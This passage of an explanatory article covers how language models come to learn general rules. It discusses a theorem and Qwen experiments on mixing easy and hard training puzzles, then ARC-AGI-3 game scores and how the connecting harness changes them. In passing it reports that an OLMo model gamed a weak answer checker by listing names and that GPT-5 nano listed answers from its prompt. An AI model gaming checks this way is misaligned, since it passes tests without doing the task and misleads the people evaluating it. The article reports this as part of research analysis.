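From 100 steps away, the model almost certainly jumps at some point, so it succeeds 50.001% of the time. If it improves to 91% correct links, its success rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points on the short puzzle but by less than 0.003 percentage points on the long one. Training on long puzzles alone therefore barely rewards following links. Training on a mixture of short and long puzzles lets the model learn the method on the short ones and apply it to the long ones.

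The theorem covers a single-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention and no ReLU units, and it assumes that the model is already more likely to go forward than backward. It also requires training puzzles to be quite easy or quite hard, though the researchers believe this condition is unnecessary. Their experiments suggest the main result extends further. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. When all the training problems had a complexity of 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. When it trained on every complexity from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2% of those problems, and with training problems only up to complexity 10, it still solved 91.6%.

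The direct method is "simple" in that it takes few steps, which is different from having low entropy or a short formula. It has an advantage because a model that sometimes switches chains has more chances to end up on the wrong one during a long walk. However, including easy cases doesn't stop a model from exploiting a weak checker. The train puzzles range from basic to hard, and the OLMo model still learned to list names when the checker accepted such answers.

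### Scores on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can work out the goals and rules of small, unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model at the time scored below 1%.

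Scores have since risen quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later overtook Astra on a general ranking of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), but such a ranking doesn't isolate the ability to infer rules.

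The 62.7% measures how efficiently Astra played compared with a person, not the share of games it solved. A level's score is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25%.

The score also depends on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard version, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in another version that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in that version with its reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the shortfall in the standard version therefore probably comes from lost information rather than an inability to find the rules.

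In the version that preserved its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a current model can find rules that work in games it hasn't seen, with about as little experience as people need. Listing answers from the prompt, as GPT-5 nano did with the trains, wouldn't help here because the prompt contains no answers.

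But the score measures actions, so it doesn't show which rule a model used when different rules lead to the same moves. Efficient play also doesn't show that a model is biased toward the rules a person would prefer.

Astra's notes provide more evidence of its method. They recorded the positions of objects, the state of each mechanism and planned sequences of moves in a compact, algebra-like notation. Written reasoning can be misleading, as the planted shortcuts showed. But Astra had to rely on these notes from one move to the next in the standard version, so they are better evidence than an explanation written to accompany an answer.

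Familiarity with similar games could also account for part of a high score. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have drawn on earlier knowledge. It scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although he can't tell from his tests what data Anthropic used.
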